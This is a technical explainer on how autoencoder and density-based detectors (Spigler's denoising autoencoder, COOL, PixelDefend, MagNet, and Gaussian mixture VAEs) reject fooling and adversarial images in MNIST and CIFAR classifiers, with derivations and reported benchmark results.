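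The Gaussian mixture used only two of the twelve available measurements, because density estimates need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. MNIST images are small, but each has 784 pixels. Applying Smyth's method to images therefore requires a much better density model, or a score that does not need the full density.

### Density and reconstruction error

A density score is usually $-\log p(x)$, so inputs with higher scores are more suspect. It relies on the model's estimate being accurate even where there were no training data, and on the inputs to refuse being less probable than ordinary ones.

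*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) explains the assumption behind using an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score. The autoencoder's code has fewer dimensions than the image, so the network has to learn a compressed description suited to the training data. It should then compress other images badly and rebuild them with significant error. But ordinary training only lowers the error on training images and does nothing to raise it on static, so a large error on static depends on how the network generalises.

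In one type of autoencoder, the denoising autoencoder, the relationship between reconstruction and density is exact. To train it, researchers add random noise to each image and adjust the network until its output is as close as possible to the clean original. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, so the best output is their average, weighted by how common each one is and how likely the noise is to turn it into the noisy image. This average is shifted from the noisy input towards regions where data are more plentiful.

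Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, calculated the size of the shift. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal reconstruction is

$$r(x) = x + \sigma^2 \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + o(\sigma^2)$$

where the last term becomes negligible beside the second as the noise shrinks. The reconstruction error therefore measures the slope of the log density and not its height.

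Slope and height often identify the same inputs as suspect. In the bell-curve example, the slope is −0.24 at $x = 1$ and −9 at $x = 10$, so the reconstruction error is about 38 times as large at 10. But suppose the two curves are centred on −5 and 5 instead. The density at 0 is then about 0.0000015, compared with 0.2 at either centre, yet the slope at 0 is exactly zero because the two sides are symmetrical. An ideal denoising autoencoder would therefore reconstruct this very improbable input perfectly.

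The review *Representation Learning* (2012) warns that a low reconstruction error does not imply a high probability, because the slope of the density is zero at the bottom of a valley as well as at a peak. A detector can use more than one score. For example, the Gaussian mixture autoencoder of Ghosh, Losalka and Black combines reconstruction error with a test in latent space.

### Spigler's denoising autoencoder

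Spigler (2017), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks*, used the link between reconstruction and slope to build a detector and tested it on fooling images. The detector adds a decoder to an ordinary convolutional classifier, so one encoder serves both. It processes an image in four steps:

1. Encode the image, and calculate the class probabilities from the code.
2. Decode the code, and measure the reconstruction error $\lVert r(x) - x \rVert_2$.
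3. Estimate whether the image lies near a peak of the density or in a valley.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3 into a score between 0 and 1, and multiply every class probability by it.

The score is

$$\tilde{c}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{D}\,\lVert r(x) - x \rVert_2\right)\Gamma(x)$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels and $\alpha$ sets how severely the score penalises a poor reconstruction. The factor $\Gamma(x)$ deals with valleys. It depends on how much each pixel of the reconstruction changes when the same pixel of the input changes:

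$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial r_i(x)}{\partial x_i} - 1\right), \qquad \Gamma(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma(x) \le 0 \\ \exp(-\beta\gamma(x)) & \text{if } \gamma(x) > 0 \end{cases}$$

Alain and Bengio showed that these derivatives estimate the curvature of the log density. $\Gamma$ leaves the score unchanged at a peak, where the curvature is negative, and reduces it in a valley, where the curvature is positive. In the example with centres at −5 and 5, $\gamma(0)$ is about 0.24 for noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. With $\beta = 10$, the value Spigler used in the fooling tests, $\Gamma$ cuts the score at 0 to about a tenth of its original value. Spigler notes that $\Gamma$ can also lower the scores of some genuine inputs.

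The theory is only a rough guide to the detector's behaviour because it assumes almost no noise. Spigler found that larger amounts worked better and used $\sigma = 0.2$ for MNIST. In practice, the score works much like a limit on reconstruction error. For MNIST with a 99% confidence threshold, Spigler set $\alpha$ to 3, so an image can pass only if its root-mean-square pixel error is below about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, however confident the classifier is.

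### The comparison with COOL

Spigler compared the autoencoder with COOL, the competitive overcomplete output layer that Kardan and Stanley designed to reduce fooling. COOL changes the output layer so that high confidence requires several units to agree. It isn't a generative model and doesn't estimate $p(x)$.

The COOL network in the fooling tests had ten output units per digit instead of one, with a single softmax over all 100. For a training image of a 7, the target is 0.1 for each of the ten "7" units and zero for the rest. To classify a new image, the network multiplies the ten outputs for each digit and rescales the product so that its maximum is 1. The product reaches 1 only when all ten outputs equal 0.1. If five are 0.15 and five are 0.05, they still add up to 1, but the rescaled product is only 0.24.

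The units start with different random weights, and training makes them give similar outputs for images like those in the training set. Softmax fixes the sum of these outputs, so one can rise only if others fall. Kardan and Stanley argue that this competition keeps the units different, so that their outputs diverge on inputs far from the training data.

The test of COOL used a new way of making fooling images. A small one-layer network turns a random image into another image, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen digit. The small network's output function keeps every pixel within the legal range. Each digit had 20 attempts of up to 10,000 updates, and an attempt succeeded if confidence exceeded 99%. A plain convolutional network was fooled in every attempt, after fewer than 13 updates on average. COOL was fooled in 47% of attempts, after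 more than 5,000 updates on average, and was about as accurate as the plain network on real digits.

Spigler repeated this test with a stricter measure of accuracy, counting a test image as correct only if the label was right and the confidence exceeded the threshold used to judge the attacks. Otherwise, a network whose confidence never exceeded 80% would withstand every attack at a 90% threshold and could still score well on accuracy, even though it would reject every real digit at that threshold. Each fooling rate below comes from 200 attempts.

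| Data and model | Accuracy at 90% threshold | Fooled at 90% | Accuracy at 99% threshold | Fooled at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | 99.23% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST, COOL | 98.1% | 34.5% | 93.54% | 4.5% |
| MNIST, autoencoder | 98.11% | 0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain network | 90.91% | 100% | 89.27% | 30.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, COOL | 87% | 0% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 77.8% | 0% | 64.87% | 0% |

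The autoencoder is clearly better on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, neither method accepted any fooling images, and COOL kept more of the real clothing images at the 90% threshold. At the 99% threshold, each method fails to give a confident correct label to more than a third of the Fashion-MNIST test images.

COOL's results also depend heavily on details of the network and the attack. Kardan and Stanley had used sigmoids, smooth functions that level off at both ends, while Spigler's network used ReLUs. When Spigler switched to sigmoids, COOL's fooling rate at the 99% threshold rose from 4.5% to 95.5%. When Spigler went back to ReLUs and let the attack take larger steps, COOL's rate at the 90% threshold rose from 34.5% to 56.5%. The autoencoder's rate stayed at zero in both tests.

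These zeros are less impressive than they look, because the attack optimised the class probabilities from before step 4, where the detector scales them. It therefore selected images for fooling the classifier, not for being easy to rebuild. Spigler also ran a version that optimised the final scaled confidence, with a 99% threshold. This version fooled the autoencoder in 1% of attempts and COOL in none. These figures do not support Spigler's conclusion that the autoencoder outperforms COOL even under this direct attack.

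These results also do not show that COOL is secure. The indirect attack had already found images that COOL accepts with 99% confidence, so such images exist and the direct search missed them. It may have failed because a product of ten small numbers has a very small gradient for gradient descent to follow. A weak search could also explain the autoencoder's 1%.

A side experiment better supports the idea behind the detector. Spigler trained an autoencoder with a strong penalty on large weights and attacked its scaled confidence. Every attempt succeeded, but the resulting images closely resembled real digits, so they were not fooling images. This should happen if the detector models the data well, because only images that look like digits would then score high. The penalty reduced accuracy at the threshold to 87.84%.

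Spigler also tested natural unfamiliar inputs by training on a single class and then presenting all ten. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.964, compared with 0.753 for COOL. A one-class support vector machine, an older and much simpler method that learns a boundary around the training data, did almost as well as the autoencoder, with 0.952.

### PixelDefend's rank test

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a density model designed for images, called PixelCNN. It works through an image row by row and predicts each value from those before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

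$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each $x_i$ is one of 256 brightness levels, so $p(x)$ is a true probability and cannot exceed 1. Because $p(x)$ is always extremely small, Song and colleagues report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and the test photographs average 3.0 bits per dimension.

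A raw probability does not tell an operator where to set a threshold. Song and colleagues solved this by ranking each new image against the $N$ training images. If $T$ of those are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T + 1}{N + 1}$$

With 50,000 training images, a new image gets a p-value of 0.01 if the model assigns it a probability at least as high as that of only 499 of them. Rejecting images with p-values below 0.01 should then exclude about 1% of ordinary images. This holds only if the model assigns new photographs about the same probabilities as the training images. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of unaltered test photographs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as this condition requires.

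A PixelCNN trained only on unaltered photographs gave lower probabilities to adversarial examples with changes of up to 8 brightness levels than to unaltered photographs. It also gave lower probabilities to photographs with random changes of the same size. The effect was weaker for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The experiment did not include fooling images.

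The figures for random changes are the most relevant to static. Rejecting images that need more than 4.5 bits per dimension would exclude 175 of 10,000 ordinary test photographs and 9,874 of the 10,000 randomly altered ones, even though the altered photographs still showed recognisable objects and the classifier labelled 87.3% of them correctly.

Pure static should be even easier to detect. At most $2^{4.5 \times 3072}$ images can have a probability high enough to pass this threshold, because the probabilities of all images sum to one. There are $2^{8 \times 3072}$ possible images, so fewer than one in $10^{3236}$ can pass. A random image will therefore almost certainly fail, however poorly the PixelCNN has learned.

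But this argument covers only images drawn at random. As many as $10^{4161}$ images can still pass the threshold, far more than there are photographs, and an attacker can search among them for one that fools the classifier. The rank test also flags only images that are less probable than the training data. An image that is more probable than nearly all the training images gets a p-value close to 1.

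PixelDefend repairs images rather than rejecting them. It moves through the image in the same order as PixelCNN, replaces each value with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original, and passes the result to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's accuracy from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tested, with changes of up to 8 levels. Adding adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training set, raised it to 69%. Repair makes sense for adversarial examples because they have a correct label to recover, which static does not.

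### MagNet's reconstruction threshold

PixelDefend uses density, while *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses reconstruction error. One of the two causes of error Meng and Chen describe is a fooling example, an image with no digit in it that the classifier must label because it cannot refuse. However, all their experiments used adversarial examples.

MagNet trains one or more autoencoders on ordinary images and rejects any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. For MNIST, Meng and Chen chose the threshold so that each detector wrongly rejected at most five of 5,000 separate real digits (0.1%). One detector summed the absolute pixel errors, which made it sensitive to small errors spread across the image. The other used Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to a few large errors.

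For CIFAR-10, MagNet adds a test that can detect a suspect image even when the reconstruction error is small. It classifies both the original and the reconstruction, and rejects the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much. Ordinary softmax often puts nearly all the probability on the same class both times, which makes differences hard to measure. MagNet therefore divides the classifier's scores by 10 or 40 before applying softmax, which spreads the probabilities out.

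Images that pass every test go through an autoencoder once more, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. This step is meant to remove small adversarial changes, while the detectors handle larger ones. A fooling image is far from any real image, so the detectors would have to catch it.

Meng and Chen count MagNet as correct on an adversarial example if it either rejects the example or gives it the original label. MagNet was correct on at least 99% of MNIST examples from nine of ten attack settings, and on 92% from the other. On CIFAR-10, the results ranged from 76.3% to 100%. MagNet lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. These attacks targeted only the classifier, but *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reports bypassing MagNet with over 99% success.

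It is unclear how well the same detectors would reject fooling images. One of the two MNIST autoencoders has three layers of small filters and no bottleneck. Its hidden layers hold 2,352 numbers for an image of 784 pixels, so it does not compress the image, and the usual reason to expect a poor reconstruction does not apply. Each pixel it rebuilds also depends only on the seven-by-seven patch around it. The network might rebuild static badly, because patches of static look unlike patches of a digit. But it cannot detect whether strokes in different parts of the image form a digit, so an evolved pattern of clean vertical bars could well pass.

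## How does the Gaussian mixture autoencoder classify and reject?

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) describes a model in which one network both classifies and detects, whereas MagNet's detectors work alongside a separate classifier. For MNIST, the encoder turns each image into a code of only ten numbers, which the system uses to choose a label and the decoder uses to rebuild the image. The system rejects an image if its code is too far from the centre of the nearest digit's cluster, or if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

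The model is a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture prior. Its training loss comes from a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, and this bound also helps explain what the two tests measure.

### The evidence lower bound

A variational autoencoder assumes that each image arises in two steps. Draw a code $z$ from the prior $p(z)$, then draw an image from $p(x \mid z)$, a distribution centred on the decoder's output $g(z)$. The density of an image is the total over all codes:

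$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

This integral usually takes too much computation to calculate. Most codes decode to something unlike $x$ and contribute almost nothing to it, so the encoder supplies a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over the codes worth considering.

By Bayes' rule, $p(x) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(z \mid x)$ for every code $z$. Taking logarithms, averaging over codes from $q$, and adding and subtracting $\log q(z \mid x)$ gives

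$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log q - \log p$ over codes drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical and positive otherwise.

The last term compares the encoder's distribution with the true distribution of codes that could have produced $x$, which is as hard to calculate as $p(x)$. This term cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a quantity that never exceeds $\log p(x)$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls this quantity the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Training raises the ELBO by finding codes that rebuild the image well and are probable under the prior.

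### A constant amount of noise

Ghosh and colleagues see two dangers in letting the encoder choose the spread of each image's codes. If the spread is too large, the codes of different images overlap and the decoder outputs a blurry average of those images. If the spread shrinks towards zero, the decoder trains only on isolated points, which leaves holes in the latent space where the decoder's output could be anything.

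They therefore fix the spread. The encoder outputs only the centre $f(x)$, and training adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of constant variance, so $z = f(x) + \epsilon$. The entropy $H(q)$ of a Gaussian depends only on its spread, so it is now the same for every image. Since

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)] - H(q)$$

training can ignore the entropy and maximise

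$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)]$$

Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, later named this design the constant-variance VAE. They argue that the noise is a key factor in making the decoder smooth, because the decoder has to produce nearly the same image for all the codes that can result from adding noise to $f(x)$.

If the decoder produces blurry reconstructions of real digits, their reconstruction errors rise, so the rejection threshold has to rise too, and more fooling images can pass.

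### One cluster per digit

The prior is a mixture of $k$ Gaussians, one for each class. Ghosh and colleagues centre each Gaussian at the one-hot code for its class, which has a 1 in that class's position and 0 everywhere else. With ten digits, the mean for "0" is $(1, 0, 0, \ldots, 0)$ and the mean for "1" is $(0, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The latent space then has ten dimensions, but it can have more. For SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers, they used 32 dimensions and filled the extra positions in each mean with zeros.

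To bring in the labels, they assume that the code contains everything the image and its label have in common, so that $p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)$. Bayes' rule also gives $p(y \mid z)\,p(z) = p(z \mid y)\,p(y)$. Apart from the constant entropy, the lower bound on $\log p(x, y)$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z \mid y) + \log p(y)]$$

If the classes are equally common, $\log p(y)$ is constant and drops out. The other two terms are logarithms of Gaussians, which are negative squared distances plus constants. Let $s^2$ be the variance of each pixel around the decoder's output and $v$ the variance of each cluster in every direction. Maximising the bound then means minimising

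$$\frac{\lVert x - g(f(x)+\epsilon) \rVert^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2}{2v}$$

averaged over the noise. The noise also adds a fixed amount to the squared distance from $\mu_y$, which training can ignore. Multiplying by $2s^2$ gives the final loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - g(f(x)+\epsilon) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

Strictly, $\alpha$ equals $s^2/v$, but Ghosh and colleagues treat it as an adjustable setting because it balances reconstruction against classification. The $\alpha$ term is a least-squares fit of the encoder's outputs to the one-hot label, so no separate classifier needs training.

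The two parts of the loss conflict. The $\alpha$ term alone would move every 7 to the same code, and the decoder could then draw only an average 7. To rebuild both a slanted 7 and an upright one, the decoder needs a different code for each. The codes for each digit therefore spread out around the mean, and a larger $\alpha$ packs them more tightly.

### Training images without labels

An unlabelled image has no $\mu_y$ to aim for. Ghosh and colleagues go back to the version of the bound without labels, where the relevant density is that of the whole mixture:

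$$p(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_j,\,vI)$$

Raising this density pulls the code towards every mean, weighted by the probability that the mean's cluster produced the code. When the clusters are narrow, nearly all of the pull comes from the nearest mean. For example, with a variance of 1/3000, a code 49% of the way from one mean to another is about $10^{26}$ times more probable under the nearer cluster.

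This can reinforce early mistakes. If the encoder initially places an unlabelled 4 nearer to the "9" mean, the prior term pulls it further towards "9". The correction has to come mainly from labelled images, which move the codes of similar-looking 4s, and partly from the reconstruction term.

### Classification by nearest mean

The ideal label $y$ for an image $x$ maximizes $\int p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid z)\,dz$. Ghosh and colleagues replace this average over codes with the single code $f(x)$, which should not affect accuracy if the clusters are far enough apart. All the clusters have the same size and weight, so the most probable class is the one whose mean is nearest to $f(x)$.

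With one-hot means, this rule turns out to be very familiar. The squared distance from a code $z$ to the mean for class $y$ is $\lVert z \rVert^2 - 2z_y + 1$, where $z_y$ is the number in position $y$. Only $z_y$ differs between classes, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest number in the code. The class probabilities are

$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{\exp(z_y/v)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/v)}$$

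This is an ordinary softmax with scores $z_y/v$. The term $\lVert z \rVert^2$, which helps measure how far the code is from all the clusters, cancels, just as $p(x)$ does.

Only the two rejection tests protect against false confidence. The Gaussian mixture alone does not, because with a variance of 1/3000, a digit gets at least 99.99% confidence if its number exceeds each of the other nine by 0.004.

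### The latent test

The latent test measures the Mahalanobis distance from the code to the mean of the predicted class. As *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* explains, this is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations between dimensions:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the cluster. If the variance is the same in every direction, $D_M$ is the Euclidean distance divided by the standard deviation.

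Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold to match the "3σ" rule, which accepts 99.73% of a one-dimensional Gaussian. In ten dimensions, small deviations in each direction add up, so a threshold of three standard deviations would accept only about 47% of codes. The squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and 99.73% of that distribution is below 26.9. The threshold is therefore $\sqrt{26.9}$, or about 5.2 standard deviations.

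For MNIST, they give the encoder's noise a variance of 1/3000. The following example assumes that each cluster has the same variance in all ten dimensions, although the spread of a trained model's codes could be different. The standard deviation is then 0.018 and the acceptance radius is

$$\sqrt{\frac{26.9}{3000}} \approx 0.095$$

The distance between any two class means is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. That is 15 times the radius, so the acceptance regions are far apart. The table shows how the test treats four codes, each compared with the mean for "6".

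| Code | Confidence in "6" | Distance from the "6" mean | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for "6", 0 for the rest | Above 99.99% | 0 | Passes |
| 5 for "6", 0 for the rest | Above 99.99% | 4 | Fails |
| 0.30 for "6", 0.29 for the rest | Above 99.99% | 1.12 | Fails |
| 0 for every digit | 10% | 1 | Fails |

The ten acceptance regions have a combined volume of about $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$, so a code chosen at random from a unit cube would almost certainly fail. But an attacker can use gradient ascent to adjust the image until its code reaches the "6" mean, much as one would raise the "6" score of an ordinary classifier. The latent test shrinks the region an attacker must reach, but it still checks only ten numbers computed from 784 pixels.

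Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, point out that a test based only on distance from the nearest mean treats all directions alike, though accepting an unknown input is most dangerous between clusters. They instead divide the distance to the nearest mean by the average distance to the others, so a code equally far from every mean scores 1. This change would matter little with acceptance regions as small as those in the MNIST example, which already exclude the space between clusters.

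### The reconstruction test

Ghosh and colleagues choose the threshold for the reconstruction test in a similar way, using the reconstruction errors of ordinary images. Both thresholds are adjustable.

Suppose that an image is uniform noise, with each of its 784 pixels drawn independently between 0 and 1, and that the encoder has nevertheless placed its code inside the "6" cluster. A pixel of this kind has a variance of 1/12. If the reconstruction $r$ does not depend on the noise, the expected squared error is

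$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{784}\left[\frac{1}{12} + \left(r_i - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right] \ge \frac{784}{12} \approx 65$$

The minimum of 65 requires a plain grey reconstruction. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, and a reconstruction made only of those two values has an expected error of $784/3$, or about 261. For comparison, Spigler's limit on MNIST at the 99% threshold corresponds to a squared error of about 7.

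The real reconstruction depends on the noise through the code, but the code's ten numbers cannot describe 784 independent pixels. Even a linear decoder designed for noise could use them to remove only ten of the 784 dimensions of variation, lowering the minimum from 65.3 to 64.5. A more complex decoder could in principle do better by folding its ten-dimensional surface tightly through the space of images, but training a smooth decoder on digits would not encourage this.

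Uniform noise is easy to reject, however. Nearly blank images, like those of Kumano and colleagues or SPOOF, are much closer to real digits in pixel values because most of an MNIST image is black. If the encoder places a completely black image in the "1" cluster and the decoder draws a thin 1 with 40 white pixels, the squared error is 40, compared with 261 for the noise. That would still exceed a limit of 7, but by less.

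### Why the tests conflict for a fooling image

Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions that an adversarial example has to meet:

1. Its code is nearest to the mean of a wrong class.
2. The code is close enough to that mean to pass the latent test.
3. The change to the original image is no larger than the attacker's limit.
4. The reconstruction error is small enough to pass the reconstruction test.

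Suppose an attacker starts with an image of a 2 and wants the label 6. Conditions 1 and 2 require the code to be inside the "6" cluster, so the decoder outputs an image of a 6. Condition 4 requires the altered image to resemble that 6, but condition 3 requires it to resemble the original 2.

A fooling image has no original, so condition 3 does not apply, and the attacker may accept any class. The remaining conditions are compatible, since every ordinary 6 meets them. The difficulty is that a fooling image, by definition, must not look like the class it is assigned. A code inside the "6" cluster should decode to something like a 6, so an image that matches its reconstruction should look like a 6 too. An attack that satisfies both tests would then tend to produce a real-looking digit, as happened when Spigler attacked an autoencoder trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

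The triangle inequality makes the argument more precise. Let $\tau$ be the largest squared error that the reconstruction test accepts, and suppose that moving a code by a distance $d$ inside a cluster changes the decoder's picture by at most $Ld$. Then any image accepted as a 6 satisfies

$$\lVert x - g(\mu_6) \rVert \le \sqrt{\tau} + L\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the acceptance radius. Every accepted image is therefore within a fixed distance of the picture that the decoder draws at the centre of the cluster. The number $L$ cannot be very small, because all the ways of writing a 6 have to fit inside a radius of about 0.095.

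With $\tau = 7$, an accepted image can differ from its reconstruction by seven pixels switched from black to white, or by about 0.09 on every pixel. Neither change would normally hide a digit. The main risk is that some codes inside the cluster might decode to pictures that are not digits. Ghosh and colleagues think this is unlikely because the latent space has so few dimensions that the training codes can cover it densely.

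This argument is plausible but not proven. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues warn that the codes of real images often do not fill the prior as the theory assumes, so a code that is probable under the prior may be unlike any the decoder was trained on. The low dimension of the codes makes this risk easier to check, because a developer can sample codes inside the ten clusters and inspect the decoded images instead of searching all possible images.

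### What each test misses alone

Reconstruction error alone can fail far from the training data. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives the example of an all-black image. An autoencoder whose layers add no constants turns zeros into zeros, so it reconstructs this image perfectly even if the training data contained nothing similar. In the Gaussian mixture model, the image would have a code of all zeros. This code is at a distance of 1 from every class mean, more than ten times the acceptance radius, so the latent test would reject the image. Zhou concludes that reconstruction error is informative only if the code lies among the codes of ordinary images.

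Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that the problem extends beyond blank images. They prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. They also trained a nonlinear autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers, and decoded a point outside the region of training codes. The image resembled none of the three digits, but its reconstruction error was 0.014, while no training digit had an error below 8.47. In another model, trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits whose code lay on the border between the classes had a similarly low error.

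A strict latent test would probably reject both images, since one code was out of bounds and the other was between clusters. But Bouman and Heskes caution that latent distance does not always help, because the code of an abnormal input can lie close to those of normal ones. Only the reconstruction test could then reject the input.

Some direct evidence supports combining the two scores. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden and colleagues trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and used the other nine as out-of-distribution inputs. When the autoencoder was trained on zeros, some other digits had lower reconstruction errors than about half of the real zeros. Adding the latent distance to the reconstruction error raised AUROC for eight of the ten training digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for 3. For 5, AUROC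 fell from 0.920 to 0.802, so adding a poor latent score can make a detector worse.

Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025) state in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an out-of-distribution input should never pass both tests if two conditions hold. The autoencoder must reconstruct every ordinary image sufficiently well, and the region that the codes of ordinary images occupy must be known precisely.

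These conditions are hard to meet with photographs. Orglmeister and colleagues built a related model that learns the positions of its class centres instead of fixing them. Its AUROC was 0.999 for distinguishing MNIST digits from similar-looking images, but only 0.653 for distinguishing CIFAR-100 photographs from similar-looking ones. It also labelled 48.8% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with about 77% for a standard classifier. They suggest that classifying many varied classes and marking out the region of ordinary codes may interfere with each other in the same latent space.

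### Do the two tests check p(x)?

Ghosh and colleagues say that their system rejects inputs for which $p(x)$ is close to zero, and that passing both tests ensures that $p(x)$ is not low. The second claim is nearly right, but it does not imply that images that fail have low $p(x)$.

If an image $x$ passes, its code $f(x)$ is probable under the prior and reconstructs the image well. But a single code contributes nothing to the integral for $p(x)$, so $p(x)$ could still be tiny if the decoder's output changed abruptly around $f(x)$ and no other nearby code reconstructed the image. If the decoder is smooth, the codes in a neighbourhood of $f(x)$ reconstruct the image about as well, and together they contribute to the integral.

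The ELBO shows how much the latent test contributes. In the MNIST example, the KL term for an accepted code is at most $26.9/2 + \ln 10$, or about 16 nats, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. Therefore

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - 16$$

The remaining term depends on the average reconstruction error when noise is added to the code. For a smooth decoder, this is close to the error without noise, which the reconstruction test limits. The model's $p(x)$ therefore has a lower bound for any input that passes both tests.

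Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because the ELBO is only a lower bound. It may be low because the encoder picked a poor code when a much better one exists. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this effect by optimising the code distribution separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's choice. The table gives average values in nats for models with ordinary Gaussian encoders.

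| Training images | Estimated $\log p(x)$ | Bound with an optimised Gaussian | Bound with the encoder's Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.8 | −91.2 | −92.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.5 | −100.5 | −104.8 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified | −816.9 | −831.7 | −869.1 |

The difference between the last two columns is the amortization gap, the shortfall caused by using one encoder for all images. It makes up about half of the total shortfall on MNIST and 72% on the simplified CIFAR-10. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) also describes it as often the larger part. These figures are for ordinary training images, on which the encoder should do well, so the gap could be much wider on unfamiliar images.

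It should be wider still on adversarial examples, because the attacker alters the image to mislead the encoder. For example, the code of the altered 2 is in the "6" cluster, so the decoder draws a 6, the reconstruction error is large, and the system rejects the image. But the altered image is still very close to the original 2, and a code in the "2" cluster would rebuild it well. Its $p(x)$ may therefore be only slightly lower than that of the original, in which case the tests have detected a mistake by the encoder rather than an improbable image.

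Random static, by contrast, really does have a low $p(x)$, because no code can rebuild it unless the decoder is extraordinarily irregular. A rejection alone does not distinguish these two situations. The size of the reconstruction error is also not a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) advises against treating it as one.

### Searching for a better code

If a rejected image might have a better code, the system can look for one. Ghosh and colleagues use this idea to relabel adversarial examples. The search ignores the encoder, keeps the decoder fixed and adjusts only the code:

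$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert g(z) - x \rVert$$

It has four steps:

1. Start at each of the $k$ class means in turn.
2. From each start, use gradient-based optimisation to change the code so that the decoded picture comes closer to the rejected image.
3. Keep the code with the smallest reconstruction error.
4. Give the image the label of the nearest class mean.

Starting the search from every mean reduces the risk that it gets stuck in the wrong cluster. A search that started only at the "6" mean might stop at the 6 that looks most like the altered 2 and never reach the "2" cluster.

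The method works on small alterations because they hardly change the distances to the decoder's pictures. An alteration of length $\lVert \eta \rVert$ changes the distance from the image to any decoded picture by at most $\lVert \eta \rVert$. Suppose the best picture of a 2 is at distance 2 from the original image, and the best picture of any other digit is at distance 8. If the search finds the best codes, an alteration shorter than 3 cannot make another digit the closest. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an alteration of length 2.8, just under this limit.

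The search returns a code even for a fooling image, because one of the pictures the decoder can produce is always closest to the input, so Ghosh and colleagues apply the two thresholds again. They reject the input as a fooling image if the best code is too far from its class mean or its reconstruction error is still too large. The distance check is necessary because the search minimises only the reconstruction error and can end at a code outside the clusters. They add that this final rejection can be skipped where fooling images are not expected, so that more inputs are labelled, and they seem to have skipped it in their own relabelling tests.

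The search is much slower than a single pass through the encoder, so they use it only on rejected images. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, use a similar search for every image, because they consider the encoder open to attack. They train a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. For a new image, each model tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Unlike the relabelling search, this one also penalises codes that are improbable under the prior. The image gets the label of the digit whose model reaches the highest lower bound on the image's log density.

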